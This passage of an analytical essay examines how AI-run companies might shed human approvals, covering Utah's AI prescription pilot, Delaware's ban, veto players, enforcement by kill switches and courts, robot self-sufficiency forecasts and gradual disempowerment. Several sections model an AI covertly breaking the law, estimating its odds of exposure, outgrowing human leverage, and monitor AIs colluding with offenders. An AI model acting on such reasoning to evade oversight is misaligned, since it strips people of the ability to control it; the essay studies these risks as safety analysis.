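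The state has meanwhile widened the experiment. In September 2026, it let Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves them for the first 100 patients and reviews them daily for the next 500. The state also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The state moved from renewals to new prescriptions in less than a year, although each step covered a narrow task and a named company.

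### Delaware's ban

Delaware moved in the opposite direction. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code* (2026) bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from being licensed as a nurse, doctor or physician assistant. It also reserves titles such as "Doctor" and "RN" for humans. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026), legislators introduced the bill on 8 January 2026 and the governor signed it on 23 April, 105 days later. The American College of Radiology reports that Oregon has passed a similar law about titles.

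The Delaware act protects a requirement that was under little immediate threat, because no AI system was about to become a nurse there. The act does not keep AI out of hospitals. Its sponsor, Cindy Romer, told legislators that patients should know who is treating them and who is accountable, according to Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026). A pilot like Utah's might be compatible with the act, because Doctronic's AI holds no licence and a human doctor's name is on the prescription, but Delaware would still have to waive its ordinary rules against practising without a licence.

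Delaware officials had their draft law on AI-run companies less than six weeks after the governor signed the act. The state was making one human requirement stricter while it considered relaxing another, which suggests that such requirements do not automatically disappear together.

### Eight requirements

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the data-centre company has eight human requirements: a contact for its registered agent, a signer for its tax form, a named person in control for its bank, someone to sign deeds, an engineer to seal the drawings, a council to rezone the land, a utility to accept the grid studies and a chip supplier's compliance officer. Suppose also that each requirement has an 80 per cent chance of disappearing within the next twenty years. All the numbers in this model are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

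If the requirements disappear independently of one another, the chance that all eight have gone is

0.8^8 ≈ 0.17, or 17 per cent.

On average, more than six of the eight human requirements disappear, but in five cases out of six the company still has at least one left. Each requirement would need about a 92 per cent chance of disappearing for there to be an even chance that all eight do.

The picture changes if one legal act could remove all eight together. Give that act a 30 per cent chance, and let the requirements disappear separately, as before, if it does not happen:

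0.3 + 0.7 × 0.17 ≈ 0.42, or 42 per cent.

Some of that increase comes from a side effect. The act also raises the chance that any particular requirement goes, from 80 to 86 per cent. To see what the link between them does by itself, keep each one's overall chance at 80 per cent. Its chance without the act must then be about 71 per cent, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.714 = 0.8. The chance that all eight go becomes

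0.3 + 0.7 × 0.714^8 ≈ 0.35, or 35 per cent.

So a common cause can double the chance of a complete exit even if no single requirement becomes more likely to disappear. If the requirements always persist or disappear together, the chance is the full 80 per cent.

An average can also hide one requirement that is much less likely to disappear than the rest. If seven of the eight each have a 99 per cent chance of disappearing and the last has only a 20 per cent chance, the chance that all eight disappear is 0.99^7 × 0.2, or about 19 per cent. That is close to where the calculation started, but here the result depends almost entirely on one institution. A forecaster who wants to know when AI systems will stop needing approvals should therefore look for the requirement least likely to disappear before counting how many have already gone.

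The company may also not need all eight. For example, it could generate its own electricity, or rent servers instead of owning a building. The table shows invented figures for the number of years until each route no longer needs a human.

| Requirement | Build on the grid | Build with a private power plant | Rent servers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Payment | 12 | 12 | 1 |
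| Land and permits | 15 | 15 | None |
| Electricity | 20 | 6 | None |
| Supplier's consent | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Slowest step | 20 | 15 | 4 |

Different institutions can change their rules at the same time, so each route takes as long as its slowest step. The AI can then choose the quickest route:

smallest of (20, 15, 4) = 4 years.

In this example, the answer is four years if renting is enough and fifteen if the AI has to own a data centre. Faster grid reform would not change either answer, because the company would still be waiting for permits even if grid electricity took ten years instead of twenty.

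Having more routes helps much less if they all share a step. Five independent routes, each with a 17 per cent chance of opening, would give about a 60 per cent chance that at least one opens. But if all five need chips from the same supplier, and there is only a 20 per cent chance that the supplier will ever sell without a human's approval, the chance that at least one route opens cannot exceed 20 per cent.

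### Causes that could remove many requirements together

In 2020, the pandemic led to dozens of separate decisions to allow remote notarisation. Riker Danzig's *Remote Notarization Laws Amid COVID-19* (2020) describes a bill, proposed by two senators in March 2020, that would have allowed it across the country immediately. Congress did not pass the bill. Governors acted first because emergency powers let each of them suspend a rule without waiting for a legislature, and because they all had the same reason to do so in the same few weeks.

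A war or a race with a rival country could give governments a similar reason to suspend rules for AI. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI systems can direct the building of robot factories without the usual red tape. Each government agrees partly because it fears falling behind the other.

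A special economic zone is an area where a government applies different rules from those in the rest of the country, usually to attract investment. China opened its best-known one in Shenzhen in 1980. Such a zone can adopt a practice well before national law allows it. In December 1987, Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a piece of land while the Chinese constitution still prohibited land transfers. China amended the constitution four months later.

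A special economic zone might remove the human requirements for an AI-run company's registration, building permits and electricity together, which makes it the closest real equivalent to the single act in the model. But officials in Shenzhen loosened the rules in stages and took seven years to reach the land auction. The government that sets up a zone also could not make a bank in New York accept the company's money or make a foreign chip supplier fill its order.

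Recognition by other jurisdictions could spread a change from one permissive place without further legislation. American states already recognise one another's companies and notarised documents, but it is less certain that they will recognise AI prescription renewals. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asked whether patients could transfer these renewals across state lines and whether some states would respond by requiring a live, licensed human.

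The difference is enormous when there are fifty states. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of dropping some requirement, independently of the others. If the AI needs only one of them, its chance is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent.

If it needs every state, then even a 95 per cent chance in each one gives only

0.95^50 ≈ 8 per cent.

Federalism is therefore a weak barrier to forming a company but could be a strong one to practising medicine nationwide. Neither figure is realistic, though, because states copy one another. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

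### Who can block a change

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis set out the standard theory of why some governments change their laws less than others. He defined a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The constitution creates some veto players, such as a president or a second legislative chamber, and politics creates others, such as a party that a coalition needs for its majority. Adding veto players makes change harder, but only if the new ones want something different from the existing ones.

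Suppose the law requires an AI-run company to get ten human approvals. The governor would like to reduce this to two, the senate to four and the house to six. Each will accept any number closer to its ideal than ten is. The house accepts the narrowest range, from three to nine, because its ideal is only four away from the current rule. The governor and the senate also accept every number in that range, so the three can agree to cut the requirement to as few as three approvals.

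If a licensing board that would like nine approvals also has a veto, at most one approval can be removed, because the board accepts only nine. If the board would like five instead, its veto changes nothing, because it accepts every number that the house accepts. Tsebelis called this absorption. Requiring many officials to sign may therefore be a weak barrier if they all think alike.

In Utah, the directors of the state's AI office and its licensing division both had to agree to the waiver. Both work in the state's Department of Commerce, so the second signature may have added little. The Medical Licensing Board clearly disagreed with them, and in April 2026, 11 of its 14 members wrote to ask for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused a day later and reminded the board that its role was advisory (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*,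 2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members had learned about the pilot from the news. With a veto, the board could probably have stopped the pilot, at least until the state offered more safeguards.

Federal law may give another agency a veto, because a state can waive only its own rules. But the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If it doesn't, the effect is much the same as if it had no veto, though it could still intervene later.

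Courts can also veto changes to these requirements, often after the changes have taken effect. In October 2020, Michigan's supreme court ruled that the governor had lacked authority to issue emergency orders after the end of April, which cast doubt on months of remote notarisations. The court had objected to how the governor suspended the rules, so the legislature was able to make the notarisations valid by passing laws in November.

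A legislature can abolish a rule without the consent of banks, insurers and suppliers, so they do not fit neatly into Tsebelis's theory, but they can still decline to rely on the change. Lawyers in Georgia showed the same caution on a small scale. The governor had made remote signing lawful, but they were still not sure that they should rely on it, and the state bar advised signing documents again.

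Gradual change is most plausible for an AI that wants to build physical infrastructure in an ordinary American county, because elected officials, a utility, several regulators and a few cautious companies all have to agree, and they want different things. Abrupt change is more plausible for a single rule or a single place. A governor suspended the notary rule in New York with one order, and two officials let an AI handle prescriptions in Utah, but neither event removed more than one kind of requirement. A complete exit from human requirements would probably need either a much stronger common cause than the pandemic or a zone that offered almost everything the AI needed within its borders.

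### Bringing a requirement back

Some requirements return automatically when the order or waiver suspending them ends. New York's emergency order lapsed in June 2021, and people there had to appear before a notary in person again until early 2022. In Utah, the office can end a waiver at any time and for any reason, and the old rule then applies again. Doctronic's first term ran out in October 2026, and continuing beyond that needed a new decision.

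How easily a state could return to human approval depends on how much people have come to rely on the machine. Doctronic received 2,317 requests in nine months, or between eight and nine a day. If a doctor took three minutes over each, that would be about 25 minutes' work a day, and the doctors could take over tomorrow. Now imagine that the AI handled 5 million renewals a year across the country:

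5,000,000 × 3 minutes ÷ 60 = 250,000 hours.

That is full-time work for 125 doctors at 2,000 hours a year each. A country could find them, but not in a day, and patients would have to wait for their medicine or go without it. The authorities might keep the waiver for that reason alone, even after discovering a problem with the AI.

Veto players can also make a requirement harder to restore than it was to remove, because they can block changes to current law, including changes that would bring back an old rule. An executive who can remove a requirement alone can exploit this. The US Treasury ended most company ownership reports with a rule that needed no vote. Congress could pass a law to bring them back, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

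Investors may also resist. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that allowed privately run zones with their own regulations and courts. The best known is Próspera, on the island of Roatán. The Honduran congress repealed the law unanimously in April 2022, and the supreme court declared the zones unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera kept operating and demanded almost $11 billion from Honduras in international arbitration, arguing that the country had promised its investors decades of legal stability. A government that made a similar promise to AI-run companies could face years of disputes over what it owed them if it repealed the law.

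## Enforcement, and whether legal or physical dependence would last longer

Próspera's survival suggests that a missing approval does not stop anything by itself. Someone has to notice that it is missing, someone with authority has to order a response, and a person or machine has to carry out the order.

### From a broken rule to a locked gate

If the data-centre company gave its bank a false name for the person who controls it and built without the required permits, the authorities could respond in several ways.

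| Response | Who might notice | Who gives the order | Who carries it out | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen account | The bank's software and compliance staff | The bank or a court | The bank's software | Payments, though the chips run until suppliers lose patience |
| Cut power line | A building inspector or the utility | A regulator or a court | A control-room operator or a line crew | The chips, once the backup fuel runs out |
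| Seized building | A creditor or a prosecutor | A judge | Sheriff's deputies | Everything on the site |

The backup fuel would not last long. Large diesel generators burn roughly 0.26 litres per kilowatt-hour, so at full load the site would need

100,000 kW × 0.26 = 26,000 litres an hour,

which is most of a road tanker. The deputies could turn the lorries away at the gate.

Each response works only if the people and machines involved do as the law requires. The rule must cover the case, someone must detect the breach, someone must order a response and someone must carry it out. If each step has an independent 80 per cent chance of happening, enforcement succeeds 0.8^4 ≈ 41 per cent of the time. But a large project deals with several authorities. If three of them each independently have that 41 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.59^3 ≈ 79 per cent.

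*What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) points out that regulators assume they can identify who is responsible, compel that person to obey and do so within a known jurisdiction. Gayan Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, thinks that AI-run organisations would strain these assumptions. Police in San Bruno, California, faced a minor version of the problem in September 2025, when they stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, state law has let officers send the company a notice instead. Benedict also considers jurisdiction largely irrelevant to AI-run organisations. That may be true of one that only trades tokens, but 100 megawatts of chips are always within some local government's jurisdiction.

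China's ban on bitcoin mining is a useful test because mining, like AI, runs a lot of chips on a lot of electricity. Beijing banned it in 2021, and China's recorded share of the world's mining fell to zero. By that December it was back to 21 per cent, according to University of Cambridge figures in *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022). LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported a share of 14 per cent in October 2025, using a different tracker. The global network had grown roughly sixfold in between, so the smaller share probably represented about four times as much computing.

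The Chinese government had plenty of police, but some provinces had cheap electricity and new data centres, and the people who ran them could make money from miners. A ban that depends on thousands of local suppliers turning away customers is weaker than it looks to the central government. A large AI data centre would be harder to overlook than a room of mining machines, although local officials might like its taxes just as much.

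Authorities sometimes know about a breach and still hesitate to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system but have no workable alternative to it. If the county hospital and the water company both rely on the data centre, a judge may well let it run for another six months. Backup systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed switchovers would make a shutdown order less disruptive.

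### How much an approval restrains different AIs

Approvals most reliably restrain the AIs that people have least reason to fear, because an AI that keeps the law needs no enforcement. If a county refuses it a permit, it stops the project, even if no inspector is there to check. It can apply elsewhere, argue for a change in the rules or wait, but it depends on permission for as long as the law requires it, however capable it becomes.

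An AI that breaks the law covertly, while humans remain in charge, has to worry about getting caught. For this AI, a human touchpoint is mainly a chance for somebody to notice something. A banker asks an odd question, or an engineer visits the site. If each of 50 dealings with outsiders carries an independent 2 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one exposes the AI is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 per cent.

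As an AI grows, it has more dealings and more to lose. It also becomes more visible, as xAI found when thermal cameras detected its turbines. Removing a signature requirement that looks pointless may do more harm than expected, because the signer also witnesses what the AI is doing.

An AI that no longer fears enforcement can ignore approvals altogether. It still has to bargain with people if it needs their work, and Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how much that is worth. In the model, people have leverage because the AI needs what they supply and because they can impose costs on it if relations break down. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human support, γ the cost people can impose as a fraction of its full output, and x the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before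 AI. An AI that does not care about people will agree to leave them that share only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

If the AI would keep 70 per cent of its productivity alone and people could impose a loss of 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.4. If those figures become 95 and 2 per cent, it falls to 0.07. Economic growth helps because, in this model, people who can produce s times as much from the same resources need only 1/s of them. A tenfold gain would bring x down to 0.1, which is still above 0.07, while a twentyfold gain would bring it to 0.05. If the AI would lose no productivity alone and people could impose no loss on it, the right-hand side is zero and no share is small enough.

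This formula accounts for a refused permit only through γ, the damage people can do in response. A fixed penalty also becomes a smaller share of the AI's output as that output grows. A fine of $45 million a year is 4.5 per cent of an output of $1 billion, but 0.0045 per cent of $1 trillion. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that more capable AI will need people less and be less vulnerable to them. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but how quickly AI stops needing people depends heavily on robots.

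### Robots, repairs and regulators

A task usually becomes technically possible before it is permitted, as happened with video notarisation and Utah's prescription renewals. Liability can keep a human in place for longer still, because nobody can sue a machine, even one that makes very few mistakes. These are good reasons to expect institutional dependence to last longest.

The tasks that still need humans are at very different stages of automation. Software could produce a sound property deed today, so the law is the main obstacle to letting it sign one. No robot can yet do an electrician's job, so nobody has had to decide whether to license a robot electrician. Even if licensing boards kept machines out of every profession for a decade after they could do the work, the last human that AI systems depend on could easily be a repairer.

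Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee have given the clearest forecasts of when AI could do without human labour. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee gave such a population less than a 10 per cent chance of existing within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

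Lee's pessimism comes partly from writing about delivery robots. Six years earlier, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, and Lee thought they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because people have to maintain them and the profits are thin.

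A humanoid robot is much harder to build. Lee doubts that today's robots can match the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. He worries at least as much about repairs. A person can work for 30 years, while a prototype robot may need fixing after a few days. Suppose AI systems relied on 100 million robots and each needed an hour of human repair a week:

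100 million × 52 ÷ 2,000 = 2.6 million full-time workers.

If each robot needed that hour only once a year, 50,000 workers would be enough. Better reliability could cut the remaining human workforce by 98 per cent without making the robots any cleverer.

The AI would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

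Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this kind of work, because chip factories cannot keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. If so, the rapid progress of AI models is evidence that useful robots are close, and better software could make robots already in production much more useful. She also allows that very advanced AI might bypass humanoid robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

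Even with good designs, making enough robots takes time. If production started at 10,000 robots a year, a figure Cotra used, and doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year, or in the tenth if production tripled every year. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the necessary abilities and robots on that scale, and does not think such a prototype exists yet.

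Shah (2026), in *They're coming for our bodies*, reported that Tesla has converted car assembly lines in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid robot, and that Elon Musk hopes to produce a million a year. Shah predicted that the whole project would fail. The assembly lines are some evidence for Cotra's side, but they do not show that the robots can do useful work. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, wrote in September that progress in physical AI was still mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos, and a video may show the one success in 100 attempts.

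Cotra is sceptical that regulation, cultural resistance or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Her reasons, in a footnote to the Planned Obsolescence post, are that the industry does not sell a heavily regulated consumer product, likes new technology and is already automating its own research. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over that part of the work itself.

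This is convincing for research and chip design, where a company mostly needs its own permission, but less so for the mines, power plants and grid connections that self-sufficient AI also needs. An AI company can buy a slow supplier, but it still needs the county council's approval, and much of the wait for a grid connection doesn't depend on whether the engineers are human.

Which dependence lasts longer therefore depends more on robots than on law. If the longest-lasting legal requirement remained for 20 years, it would outlast the need for human labour by 10 years on a ten-year robot forecast, but on Lee's median forecast the need for labour would outlast it by 30 years. The evidence so far favours Lee's ordering, because robots have not yet shown the kind of progress outside the laboratory that AI has made on computers. If Cotra is right that better minds are most of what robots lack,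 that could change within a few years, and approvals would then be the last dependence for a while.

### When approval survives without influence

An approval can also stop mattering while the law still requires it. Every act of the British Parliament needs royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The monarch is therefore a human touchpoint in the strictest sense, but has almost no power over the result.

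*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that human approvals in general could weaken in the same way. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without people. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to apply the law. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If most of that went to AI systems and their owners instead, governments would have less reason to keep voters educated, prosperous or content.

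In this account, companies and governments replace people because the machines are cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind, so no AI has to seize power. Politicians still pass laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. A county council could keep voting on data centres in the same way, with an AI-written report to consult and a budget that depends on the data centres it has already approved.

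In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that this would disempower everyone. He argues that people who own capital would receive the income that workers lost, and that those who run governments and AI companies would keep their formal powers. If their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted, these people could ask whether they were about to lose control, and act on the answer. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people gaining far too much power, or than AI pursuing its own aims. He also expects a gradual problem to leave time for a response.

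Kulveit replied below Davidson's post that formal power may not remain real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how it is spent. An AI that works for a ministry may serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's. Another commenter objected that kings did not drift quietly into irrelevance. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later monarchs gave up powers with that in mind.

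The history seems to support both of them. The signature outlived the power, as Kulveit says, but other people had to fight to get that power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, broadens the objection by criticising gradual scenarios for including the feedback that makes things worse but leaving out the opposition that might slow or reverse the trend. People may also react to the effects they expect from AI long before those effects occur, as with Delaware's ban on AI nurses and the local bans on new data centres.

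Opposition only helps if the people who object control something the AI needs. In Mohseni's model, if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, competition leaves each group with no more than it would have had without a deal. Nominee directors such as Lu Zhang are in roughly this position, which helps to explain why they charge so little. A utility has far more leverage if it is the only one that can connect a site, but its other customers benefit only if the utility or its regulator looks after them.

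### Machines that enforce the rules

Machines are already replacing some of the people who carry out orders. In June 2025, the governor of Texas signed a law that lets the state's grid operator disconnect data centres remotely when the grid is under extreme stress. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* called this power a "kill switch". The power applies to users of 75 megawatts or more that connect from January 2026, according to Utility Dive, so it would cover our data centre if the company built it in Texas. With some exceptions, the equipment must be installed before the site is connected, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). Another firm, Perkins Coie, said developers were planning around the requirement before regulators had finished the detailed rules.

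With such a switch, nobody has to send a crew to the substation. A person still decides whether to use it, and the law provides it for grid emergencies, not for use against companies that lie to their banks. But legislators could more easily extend the use of an existing switch than have one installed in a data centre whose owner objects.

Armed force is changing too. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots, without infantry, to capture Russian soldiers. Human operators controlled the machines from a distance and still made the decisions, but far fewer people had to be willing to go into battle.

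The need for people willing to enforce the law has been a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that a government which antagonises them may fall. Nobody can bribe or frighten a remote switch, so it is a better way to enforce rules against a rich AI company. But it also works for whoever controls it, including an intruder or an official who should not be using it.

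Software may take over detection as well. Benedict suggests that AI systems could watch autonomous organisations in real time and alert regulators, who would have their own means of shutting an organisation down. Human inspectors could hardly keep up with a company that makes thousands of decisions an hour, so some of this monitoring will probably have to be automated.

Mohseni shows how it could go wrong. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave people 20 per cent of the resources they control, while others keep everything and use it to multiply. Monitors catch 60 per cent of the offenders and take half of what they have, so an offender expects to lose 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent. That is more than the 20 per cent it gains by cheating, and offenders die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, some of them are offenders too, and detection gets worse as offenders spread. The tipping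 point is

1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 33 per cent.

Offenders still die out below that share but take over above it. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. These might be people, or AI systems built separately enough not to share the same faults.

Law might keep protecting people after they have lost all other leverage, but something would have to enforce it. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would be either another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. A rule that every data centre needs a human signature would then last only as long as AI systems kept enforcing it.
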